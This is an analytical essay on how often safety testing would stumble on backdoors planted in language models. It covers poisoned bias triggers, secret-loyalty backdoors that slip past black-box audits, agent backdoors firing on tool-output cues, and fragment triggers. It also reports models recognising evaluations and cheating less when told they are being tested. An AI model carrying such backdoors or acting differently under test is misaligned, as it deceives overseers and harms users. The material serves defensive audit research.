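Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) defined this kind of backdoor precisely in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The attacker chooses a trigger scenario, which is the set of all instructions that fit a description such as "discussing Joe Biden", and a virtual prompt, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." When an instruction fits the scenario, the model answers as if the user had added the virtual prompt to it. Otherwise it answers normally. Someone who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan therefore gets a hostile one.

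The team planted such backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Alpaca instructions, then asked it 200 new open-ended questions about each topic. ChatGPT judged which replies were negative. The last two columns use those rates to calculate the chance that five independent questions on the topic produce at least one negative reply:

| Topic | Negative replies, clean model | Negative replies, backdoored model | At least one in five, clean | At least one in five, backdoored |
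|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 0% | 95% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 27% | 99.8% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 41% | 85% |

A tester who asks a handful of questions about the trigger topic will probably activate the backdoor, but noticing that this has happened is much harder. One negative reply about abortion is almost no evidence of a backdoor, because the clean model also replies negatively one time in ten. Yan and colleagues read the replies themselves and found the bias hard to identify without looking things up.

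Average scores also hide the problem. GPT-4 rated the clean model's answers about Biden 7.3 out of 10 and the backdoored model's 5.3. On 218 general instructions, the two models scored 5.1 and 5.0. If one test question in 100 concerned Biden, that 2-point drop would lower the overall average by only 0.02 points. A tester would notice the drop only by grouping the scores by topic.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., February 2026) repeated the attack on Llama 2 with the same three topics. A judge model rated each reply's negativity from 0 to 1, and the unmodified model averaged 0.13 on every topic. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the average rose to 0.25 for abortion, 0.45 for Biden and 0.51 for OpenAI. In a variant that trained the model to give a normal answer followed by a biased one, all three scores were 0.52 or 0.53.

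Backdoors meant to make the model more favourable hardly worked. The best one lowered the score only from 0.13 to 0.10, partly because the model was already positive about all three topics. A tester would be unlikely to notice such a small change, but it would also do little for the attacker.

Das and colleagues also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects, including US history and law. The model scored 0.46 both before and after they planted the backdoors. Some of the questions may well touch on abortion law, so the benchmark could have contained the trigger. But a model that answers with a single letter can't describe anything negatively, so the score would look the same whether or not the trigger was present.

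### How exposure depends on the subjects a suite covers

A trigger topic can appear throughout one benchmark and be absent from all the others. One trigger scenario in the 2023 experiments was writing Python code, and its harmless payload was an extra line that prints "pwned!". HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 164 Python problems, all of which fit the scenario. Running it once is certain to present the trigger, whereas running 100,000 history questions probably never will. But HumanEval grades a program by whether it returns the right results, so the extra line might not lower the model's score.

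Narrower subjects are less clear-cut. Consider three possible triggers: abortion, a minister in a mid-sized country, and a small software company. Anthropic's published counts provide a realistic suite, with 1,350 pairs of political prompts, 600 election requests and about 13,500 other inputs, mostly about cybersecurity. The table counts each political pair as one input, and its trigger rates are guesses:

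| Trigger | Rate in political pairs | Rate in election requests | Rate in other inputs | Expected inputs with trigger | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 29 | over 99.9% |
| The minister | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in a million | 1.0 | 64% |
| The company | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.015 | 1.5% |

Averaged over the whole suite, one input in 530 is about abortion. This average does not apply to other suites. For 13,500 cybersecurity prompts, it would give an expected count of about 25 inputs about abortion, but the rate for cybersecurity prompts gives 0.135, with a 13% chance of at least one.

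The result for the minister depends on whether the people who wrote the political prompts happened to think of that country. If they did, they may have written a dozen prompts about its government; otherwise there may be none. The 64% figure assumes that mentions are independent, so it is probably too high.

More tests of the same kind would barely help with the company's name, since it would take about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of including it even once. In real use, a customer who uses the model to compare software suppliers might mention the company in one question out of 100, which is 10,000 times the rate in the tests. The company is much better placed than the developer to find this backdoor, because it knows which name to try.

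Anthropic's counts are too coarse to show which people or companies its prompts name. The bare model gave roughly 3,600 answers to scripted harmful requests. If each came from a different prompt, and the prompts were spread evenly over the 16 policy areas and seven languages, each area would have about 225 prompts, or about 32 per language. Thirty-two prompts about fraud in one language can't mention many companies. The automated audit is mostly in English, so it does little to fill the gaps in other languages.

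A developer could fairly easily measure which subjects its safety tests cover. Software can tag the people, organisations and places that a text mentions, and a language model can sort inputs by topic, as Zhao and colleagues did for WildChat. Doing the same for a sample of real traffic would show which subjects users often raise but its tests rarely include.

The developer could then fill the gaps deliberately. Suppose a tester asks 20 open-ended questions about each of 1,000 people, companies and issues, 20,000 in all. If a clean model answered negatively 10% of the time on every subject, about 11 of the 1,000 would produce six or more negative replies by chance. A backdoor as strong as the one for abortion would have a 66% chance of producing that many. Asking more questions about the dozen or so flagged subjects would take little extra work, but the first round would miss about a third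 of such backdoors. Real models are also more negative about some subjects than others, so there would be more false alarms.

### An audit of models loyal to one politician

Some backdoors fire only when a prompt involves a particular person and also meets another condition. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician, whom they call A. The backdoor fires when a user shows extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A. The model then encourages the user to take harmful action, which it would normally refuse to do. The backdoor isn't meant to fire on ordinary questions about A or on extremism on behalf of somebody else.

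Each model's backdoor fired on about 70% of 200 new conversations that met both conditions. It fired on 1.5% to 2.5% of conversations that were about A but lacked the right kind of extremism, and on at most 1% of those about other politicians. The training data included many counterexamples of both kinds. A fourth model, trained without these counterexamples, fired on 22% of the conversations about A that lacked the right kind of extremism and on 19% of those about other politicians. Among the other politicians, those who resembled A set it off most often.

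Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as outsiders would, without looking inside them. They used five fixed methods:

- They asked the model directly about its loyalty.
- They wrote the first words of its reply and let it continue.
- They did the same with a supposedly private scratchpad.
- They removed the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about a secret loyalty.
- They let the model write both sides of a conversation.

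Each method used ten prompts, three times each, which makes 150 replies per model at each of five levels of knowledge. The table gives the share of replies that exposed the loyalty, after a person had checked every apparent success:

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | 7B, no counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
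| The above, and the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, and A's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Both the condition and A's name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

The auditor found nothing before learning the politician's name, even after learning exactly what kind of user activates the backdoor. Direct questions worked best at the fourth level, succeeding 7% to 17% of the time. The untrained versions of the models produced no confirmed successes at any level.

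These zeros mainly show that these models rarely confess, and they are weaker evidence about accidental activation than they look. Most of the prompts are requests for the model to reveal a loyalty, and few are written like messages from the kind of user who would activate it. The judge also had instructions to accept a confession only if it named A and gave the right condition and behaviour.

The automated audits address the question more directly. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an open-source tool in which an investigator model plays the user, and ran 20 sessions for each model at each level. Human readers found no activation at the first three levels. At the fourth, Petri's scores for the trained models were close to those for the untrained ones. When the investigator knew both facts, the backdoor activated in 40% of sessions at the smallest size, 50% at the middle size and 40% at the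 largest. However, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its sessions, probably because such a small model often goes along with extreme requests from anyone.

It makes sense that knowing the condition alone didn't help. If the investigator plays an extremist supporter of a different politician in each session, picked at random from 200, it has about a 10% chance of picking A in 20 sessions. If the backdoor fires in half the sessions that get everything right, the chance of activating it is about 5%.

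Trying all 200 politicians 20 times each would take 4,000 sessions, about as many as Anthropic ran in its entire audit, and would cover only one activation condition. Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search over people and conditions computationally prohibitive, but that seems too pessimistic if the tester has a short list of conditions. If the backdoor activates 50% of the time, five sessions per politician would give a 97% chance of activating it at least once, so 1,000 sessions could cover all 200 politicians for one condition.

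The tester would still need comparisons with other politicians to interpret the results. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed methods on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other names in place of A's. They got apparent successes in 4% to 8% of replies for those names, compared with 18% for A. The gap is suggestive, but they had only 50 replies per name, and a real audit would need more.

Even a tester who knows everything about a backdoor may fail to activate it, though it works well for its designers. Three further models learned the loyalty from data diluted with ordinary chats. Their backdoors activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the experimenters' own held-out conversations, but in only three of the 60 best-informed Petri sessions (5%). The investigator's conversations evidently differed from the training examples in some way that affected activation, so the attack success rate reported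 in a paper can be much higher than the rate in someone else's test.

An ordinary safety suite could meet this trigger by accident, since testers are likely to include requests about political violence. Suppose a suite has 500 conversations with extremists, one in 100 concerns A, and half of the users in those conversations support A. The suite then meets the condition 2.5 times on average. If the backdoor fires 70% of the time when the condition is met, there is an 83% chance that it fires at least once. If only one conversation in 5,000 concerned A, the chance would be 3%. The higher rate might apply if A is a world leader, and the lower rate if A is a regional governor.

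Testers would easily see the payload, because the model helps with something it should refuse, but they could easily mistake it for an ordinary failure. By the estimate above, Anthropic's bare model gave about 190 harmful replies out of 3,600. One or two more involving the same politician would probably not stand out unless someone sorted the harmful replies by whom they favoured.

### Narrow and broad activation

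Lamerton and Roger's backdoor is a limited example of a secret loyalty. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use this term for cases where somebody has deliberately made a model advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive.

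*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes the range of situations that activate a loyalty from the range of actions the model then takes. The narrowest loyalties activate only on a password or some other specific signal. With the broadest, the model looks for chances to help the principal in every conversation. The actions range from a single fixed act to whatever the model judges most useful. The 2023 backdoors fall between these extremes, since their trigger is a whole topic and their payload is a slanted response.

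Tests have more chances to set off a backdoor that activates more broadly. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a research note from the think tank Forethought, guesses that today's audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, but says password-triggered ones are very hard to catch. The loyalty may also spread further than the attacker planned. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the hypothetical example of someone who trains a model to favour North Korea on a few relevant subjects and gets one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere. Almost any political test would expose this broader loyalty.

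But a loyalty that activates often usually has to act mildly, or users would notice it too. A mild slant looks like the opinions or leanings that models have without any backdoor. Suppose testers run 10,000 inputs. A narrow backdoor that fires on one input in a million, with a blatant payload that a reader notices 90% of the time, has a 0.9% chance of being noticed at least once. A broad backdoor that fires on 1% of inputs would activate about 100 times, but if each slanted answer has only a one in 1,000 chance of making a reader suspicious, the chance of it being noticed at least once is still only about 10%.

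Comparing many answers is a better way to look for a slant than reading them one at a time. Suppose the tester collects 100 answers about the principal and 100 about someone comparable. A difference as large as the one for abortion in the 2023 experiments, 32% negative against 10%, would be about four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. To be equally sure of a smaller difference, such as 13% against 10%, the tester would need about 3,600 answers on each side.

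The tester also has to choose whom to ask about. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if insiders with access to training are included. With 200 answers per principal, including the comparison, the short list takes 5,000 answers and the long one up to 400,000. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that defenders can list the plausible principals, which they can't do for arbitrary trigger strings, but that each check takes much more work than trying a string. A list of powerful people would also leave out the small software company.

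A statistically significant difference in how a model treats two politicians doesn't prove that anyone planted it. No two politicians are fully comparable, and the model may be repeating what its training data contained. Asking other companies' models the same questions would help, because they probably share many of the same ordinary biases, but a single attacker is unlikely to have tampered with all of them.

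It can be hard to establish why a deployed model behaves as it does. In July 2025, for example, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The lookup was at least visible as a separate step. Testers would have had far less evidence if the model had only favoured Musk's views in its answers.

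### Languages

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the Gaperon models, a French-English family released with deliberately planted, harmless backdoors. The trigger is a particular sequence of three Latin words, and the payload is a switch from English to French or German. This could be mistaken for a language trigger because the output changes language, but when estimating exposure it belongs with rare strings and fixed phrases.

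The trigger is a specific Latin phrase, not Latin in general. Lasnier and colleagues made up ten fake Latin triggers for each target language, matched to the real one in length, and used them as the no-trigger condition. That comparison would make little sense if any Latin phrase made the model switch languages. A set of questions on Roman history could therefore contain plenty of Latin and still have almost no chance of activating the backdoor.

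Inside the models, the trigger uses some of the same attention heads (components that pass information between words) as real languages do. The researchers ranked the heads by how much they mattered for the trigger and for the natural output language, and three to six of the top ten were the same in both lists. The overlap is in how the model switches language, and it doesn't make French text a trigger. Even if French text did activate the backdoor, the output wouldn't reveal it with this payload, because a French question normally gets a French answer.

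Someone reading replies to English questions would easily notice an accidental switch to another language, especially to German. An unexpected French reply might pass for an ordinary slip because Gaperon's training data contains so much French. An automatic grader that checks only for the right letter or number might miss a switch to either language.

If a backdoor's trigger really were the user's language, it would behave much like a date trigger, because a test suite would contain the language in many prompts or in none. Anthropic's scripted harmful requests would contain the trigger hundreds of times if it were one of their seven languages, and never otherwise. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark with 250 problems in each of ten languages, would contain it 250 times or never, although a payload unrelated to arithmetic might not show up in the answers.

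Testers can cover languages far more easily than topics because there are fewer of them and machine translation is cheap. Twenty requests in each of 100 languages make 2,000 inputs, and a backdoor that fired on only a quarter of the requests in its language would have a 99.7% chance of firing at least once. The person or model checking the replies has to be proficient enough in the language to notice something wrong. The advantage disappears if the attacker combines language with another condition. If the backdoor needs both a particular language and a particular topic out of 1,000, the same coverage would require two million inputs. A suite of harmful requests translated into every language would still miss the backdoor if the topic never came up in the original.

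## Cues from the setting in which the model is used

A backdoor's trigger can be part of the setting in which the model is used, such as a company's name in its private code, permission to run commands, or notes from last week's work. Asking "Why is this test failing?" could then activate the backdoor in a coding assistant where that cue is present, but not in an empty chat window, however many testers ask it there.

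In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) describes a trigger as a condition on four things: the current message, the environment (such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents), stored memory, and the harness (the program that connects a model to its tools and controls what it may do). Most benchmarks vary only the message. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat interface can't certify how it will behave in a different harness.

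### What different tests include

The table shows where each feature of the setting usually turns up in testing:

| Feature | Tests that usually include it | Tests that usually leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's name and system prompt | Automated audits, tests of the developer's own products | Fixed benchmarks run through the API |
| Tools and permissions | Agent benchmarks, audits with simulated tools | Question sets, scripted harmful requests |
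| Repository contents | Coding-agent benchmarks, staff use | Almost everything else |
| Long conversations | Automated audits, simulated users, human red-teaming | Question sets, scripted harmful requests |
| The model's own earlier replies | The same tests as for long conversations | Question sets, replays of another model's conversations |
| Memory from earlier sessions | A few specialised benchmarks, staff use | Almost everything else, because each test starts afresh |

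A test may include a feature of the setting but not the specific version that triggers the backdoor. An investigator model can write a system prompt for an invented bank, but it will name a particular real customer only by chance. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, draws its 500 tasks from just 12 open-source projects, so it can activate a backdoor triggered by a repository's name only if that repository is one of the 12, which rules out private repositories. When the developer's staff use the model, they bring in private code and long sessions, but the code and the company are always the developer's own.

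Simulated tools have a similar weakness. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing customer-service agents in simulation before release. The simulation kept the real tool descriptions, but tools that change or store data returned made-up responses. The team could run 100 sessions in under ten minutes and catch failed tool calls, but did not test persistent state or side effects. A cue that exists only in a company's real records would therefore be missing.

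Triggers that depend on memory are even harder to test for. One scenario in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) spreads 24 messages over 24 sessions with a code-review assistant, and only four of the messages contain part of an attack. The benchmark is for detecting attacks by users, not backdoors, but a backdoor trigger could also build up over several sessions. A test that clears the memory after each message could send all 24 without activating such a trigger.

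There seems to be no published count of how many safety tests use a single turn or run without tools. Anthropic's system card gives partial figures. Its thousands of scripted harmful requests are single prompts, while its influence-operations test has 160 longer conversations and its automated audit has about 4,100 sessions. Public chats also tend to be short. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that roughly 67% had two user messages or fewer, including the 3% of all samples that were a single greeting.

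### Why more questions of the same kind don't help

Suppose a backdoor can fire only from the user's second message onwards. A benchmark that sends one message and records one reply never meets this condition, so ε, the chance that a single input activates the backdoor, is zero. The chance of activating it at least once in m inputs, 1 − (1 − ε)^m, is then also zero, however large m is. An adaptive tester who starts a new conversation for every attempt would also fail to activate it.

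A trigger that requires a second turn is a worse problem for testers than a rare word. Doubling a single-turn test suite roughly doubles its small chance of including "petrichor", but the chance of a second turn stays at zero. The rule that a clean result on n tests puts the trigger rate below about 3/n still holds, but only for single-message conversations.

Testers can sometimes gain more by rearranging the same questions than by adding new ones. If a tester groups 10,000 questions into 1,000 conversations of ten, 9,000 of them meet the condition of coming after the first message. The results are somewhat less independent, since an early answer can influence later ones. Likewise, a tester learns more about tool-dependent backdoors by running 100 existing requests with a command line attached than by writing 10,000 new requests without one.

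### Combining several cues

A backdoor can also require several features at once. Suppose that 10% of test sessions are long, 5% include a particular tool and 1% name a particular customer. If the three features are independent, they occur together in one in 20,000 sessions (10% × 5% × 1% = 0.005%). A suite of 10,000 sessions would then have a 39% chance of containing at least one session with all three.

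Independence is a poor assumption here, because testers design sessions as a whole. Agent tests tend to be long and to have tools, while simple question sets have neither. All four rows below have the same 10%, 5% and 1%:

| How the features go together | Share of sessions with all three | Expected in 10,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.005% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 80% of sessions with the tool are long, and the customer's name is independent of both | 0.04% | 4 | 98% |
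| 90% of sessions naming the customer have the tool, and 80% of those are long | 0.72% | 72 | over 99.9% |
| The customer's name appears only in short sessions | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The third row might describe a suite with a realistic simulation of the customer's system, and the fourth might describe one in which the name appears only in a list of questions about companies. It is impossible to tell these suites apart from the separate percentages, which show only that at most 1% of sessions have all three features.

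The 98% and 99.9% figures also assume that sessions are independent. If all 100 sessions that name the customer come from one scenario, either about 72 of them match or none do, depending on its author's choices. A developer can count the sessions that have all three features instead of estimating, because its logs record the length, tools and system prompt of every session.

The three features may be part of the customer's everyday work. If 72% of the customer's real sessions have all three, there is a 98% chance that at least one of three ordinary sessions will meet the condition. A short trial in the customer's own system can therefore be a better test for this backdoor than 10,000 of the developer's sessions, if somebody checks what the model did.

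### Microsoft's demonstrations with agents

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published several demonstrations of backdoors in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let attackers run code on a victim's machine. Two related papers describe the triggers in enough detail to judge which tests would include them.

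Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, altered a handful of neurons in three open models so that a cue would make them issue a fixed command. They consider cues in the user's request, such as the name of a repository or an organisation, and cues that appear later, such as the name of a server in a tool's output. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, recounts a further example in which the agent comes across a new date partway through a routine task.

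A question-and-answer benchmark can include a cue that appears in the user's request, although it is unlikely to name a private repository. It can't include a cue that appears in a tool's output, because the model has no tools. An agent benchmark could include either kind, but a public one won't contain a server name that only one company uses.

In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues used a much more common cue for the tool-output version, a string that already appeared in about half of their agent sessions. Seven similar sessions would have a 99% chance of containing it at least once, so a tester running any ordinary agent benchmark would activate this version almost immediately. The high success rates therefore show that such backdoors can work, but not that tests would miss these ones.

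False firings seem to be rare. On one of the models, the command never appeared in 2,104 recorded sessions without the request cue or in 2,169 without the tool-output cue. By the 3/n rule, the false firing rate is below about 0.14% for similar sessions. Perhaps half of the sessions without the tool-output cue were single questions, such as competition mathematics, so the limit for agent work is nearer 0.3%. The agent sessions also made at most two calls to the model, whereas a real coding task can take hundreds, and the backdoor could fire by mistake on any of them.

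Two edited versions of one model each solved 37 of 88 command-line tasks that lacked the cue, while the original solved 41. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the ordinary scores were little help in detecting the edits.

In *Kerkoporta*, where the agent finds the cue in a file or file name, a test without tools can't meet the condition either. The paper also shows that an attacker can make the backdoor work across several harnesses or tie it to one. If it is tied to one, a tester using another could present the right cue in the right file thousands of times without activating the backdoor. The highest success rate, 96.2%, is little help in predicting the result of such a test.

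The harness also affects whether the payload works. Programs that run agents accept commands in different formats and ignore anything else. When Zeng and colleagues tried one of their edits in a format it hadn't been fitted to, the model produced the exact action only 40% of the time. A tester using a harness that the backdoor wasn't fitted to might therefore activate it but get a malformed command that never runs. The tester would see that command in the model's raw output but not in a log of executed commands.

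Pogorelec reports that Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique. The company recommends adding tests designed to uncover hidden triggers and comparing a model's weights with those of the original. The comparison doesn't require activating the trigger, so it is especially useful when the cue may be in a system that the tester can't reproduce.

### Models that suspect a test

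A model can also infer from the overall setting that an input is a test. If a backdoor fired only on inputs that the model classified as real use, ε would be the share of test inputs that it misclassified.

That share may now be small. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model with this hypothetical backdoor had the same rate, and the other 4% of cases were scattered at random through the tests, a set of 100 inputs would still have a 98% chance of including at least one that met the condition. The model would have to suspect an evaluation in almost every case for the backdoor to stay inactive throughout a large test suite.

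The 4% that arouse no suspicion are unlikely to be a random sample. They may mostly be questions that resemble everyday use, while the elaborate agent scenarios, where a payload such as a tool call could appear, all arouse suspicion. The effective rate for that payload would then be close to zero. However, a model may consider that it is being tested and then dismiss the idea, so 96% is probably an upper estimate of how often a model would act on its suspicion.

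Earlier measurements were much lower. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. The figures come from different tests and definitions, so they show a rise but not its exact size.

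A model's written remarks can be a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A tester who searched the transcripts for remarks about tests would have wrongly concluded that recognition was falling.

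A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas models hiding bad behaviour would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, and a correct purpose shifted them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

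*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect in a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated on a task by taking an obvious shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but if the result holds, a single line in a test prompt can hide most instances of an ordinary fault.

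Recognising a test, or behaving differently during one, is not evidence of a backdoor. Many models from different developers recognise tests from cues such as implausible scenarios or a file called "grader.py". Training can also unintentionally teach a model to behave better when it is tested. A difference between behaviour in tests and in real use is suspicious only if it involves a specific, unusual action that recurs in particular settings, and even then testers need to rule out ordinary causes. Recognition matters for estimating accidental activation because it makes a clean test result less informative about real use, even if no one has planted a backdoor.

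### Replaying real sessions

Testers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The model awaiting release then wrote the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looked for new ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

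This method makes ε nearly equal to δ for the part of real use that it samples. It includes real subjects, wording and conversation lengths without anyone having to think of them. If 100,000 replayed replies produced no noticed firings, the rate of noticed firings in similar use would be below about one in 33,000. The upper limit on the trigger rate would be higher if the payload was easy to overlook.

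Models also suspected a test far less often in replayed conversations than in traditional tests, at rates close to those in real traffic. This would matter most for a backdoor that activates only when the model doesn't suspect a test.

The published results concern ordinary misbehaviour, which replay predicted fairly well. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where replay could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts. Its predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

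For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model did about as well overall. That assumption is useless for a newly planted backdoor, because the previous model's rate would be zero. The audit for new behaviours would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 called its search tool as if it were a calculator, before the model's release and without anyone knowing about the habit in advance.

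Replay's largest error involved the same habit, which it predicted GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as in how tools behaved. If such differences can make replay miss 95% of the occurrences of an ordinary habit, they could make it miss every firing of a backdoor that needs an exact tool response.

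Privacy restrictions limit replay where contextual cues are most likely. The main experiments used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API and the Codex coding agent, and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. These exclusions remove most customers' names and system prompts, and most private code. Replay could therefore cover everyday chat thoroughly and still have no chance of activating a backdoor aimed at one company's coding agent.

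Outside testers normally can't see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat as a substitute and predicted real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. But for six kinds connected with agent work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it would also be poor at presenting cues from tools or repositories.

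Replaying agent sessions is harder because the new model may act differently from the old one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives a new model the recorded tool outputs from a real investigation. These would include any server names in the outputs, which are the kind of cue that Zeng and colleagues put in tool outputs. The recording has no results for commands the old model never ran, so the replay becomes less realistic once the two models act differently. Still, the log would show an unexplained extra command even if the recording had no result for it.

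OpenAI also paused internal use of a long-running model and then built tests from incidents involving it. It argues that tests should match the mix and length of real sessions, and found that improving results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use. However, such tests focus on settings where something has already gone wrong, and a backdoor that has never been triggered will not have caused an incident to base a test on.

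Customers can replay their own sessions more easily than developers or outside researchers can, because they have the system prompts, tools, code and stored memory. With an open model, they can run everything on their own machines without sharing logs. A few hundred replays in an isolated copy of the real system, with every command and network request recorded, would cover combinations of cues that a general test suite can't reach. Customers would need to repeat the replays as the system changed, because earlier ones would not cover new projects or servers.

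## Backdoors that fire without their exact trigger

A tester can activate a backdoor without its trigger if the model has learned a looser condition than the attacker intended. Some training examples pair the trigger with the payload, and others have no trigger and a normal answer. Many rules fit such examples equally well. The training examples for Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" backdoor fit the rule that the model should agree with the user after that phrase. If neither word appears in the clean examples, the training data also fit the rule that it should agree after "Quartz", or after any short label with a colon. The data don't favour the intended rule until a clean example contains one word without the other.

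Attack success rate and clean accuracy don't distinguish between these rules, because each rule produces the payload after the full phrase and a normal answer to a plain question about Peru. The rules differ only on prompts that partly match the trigger, such as a geology question that begins with "Quartz".

Near misses matter because they are usually much more common than the exact trigger. If they are 100 times as common and each is a tenth as likely to activate the backdoor, they cause ten times as many activations as the trigger does. These activations are part of the false firing rate f in the formula for the chance of activation, so f rises with the share of near misses in a test suite.

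### Fragments of a sentence about a film

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, introduced a way to measure this looseness. They trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a whole sentence as the trigger: "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Hardly any reviewer would write exactly that, but many might write part of it. They added the sentence or a fragment of it to reviews and counted how often the model gave the attacker's chosen label instead of the correct one:

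| Text added to the review | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.9% | 94.4% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.8% | 39.6% |

Two of the three fragments activated the backdoor almost as well as the whole trigger. The longest fragment, with nine of the trigger's 14 words, worked least well, so the number of matching words is a poor predictor of how well a fragment works. All three begin with the same five words, which are probably not enough by themselves to activate the backdoor.

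Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word influences the result. In the backdoored model, the trigger sentence drew nearly all the attention at the position BERT uses for its final decision. A fragment of the sentence still drew a large share. They suggest that the backdoor fires once enough trigger words are present, which fits two of the fragments but doesn't explain why the cinema fragment did so much worse.

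A backdoor that responds to a fragment of its trigger could be far more likely to activate by accident. Suppose, as a guess, that the full sentence appears in one review in ten million and the fragment about friends in one in 2,000. A set of 10,000 reviews would then have a 0.1% chance of containing the full sentence, but would contain the fragment about five times on average. If half of all reviews already deserve the attacker's label, the backdoor could change the result for only half of the reviews containing the fragment, but the chance of at least one wrong label would still be about 92%.

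This would not show up in the accuracy score, though. The backdoored model's accuracy was 93.41%, compared with 93.46% for the clean one, a difference of about 12 reviews in a test set of 25,000. A user who wrote a scathing review that mentioned going with friends, and saw it labelled positive, would be more likely to notice. Yang and colleagues saw this kind of exposure as a problem for the attacker.

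### Changing definitions of false triggered rate

Yang and colleagues defined a false triggered rate for any piece of text other than the true trigger. It is the share of inputs that receive the attacker's label when that text is present, counting only inputs that should receive a different label. A trigger's rate is the average over the fragments of it that people would plausibly write. In practice, the researchers used five fragments per trigger.

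They inserted the fragments into reviews because too few reviews in a test set contain them naturally. A false triggered rate of 64% therefore means that the backdoor fires on 64% of inputs that contain the fragment. To estimate how often it fires on ordinary inputs, a tester has to multiply that rate by how often the fragment occurs.

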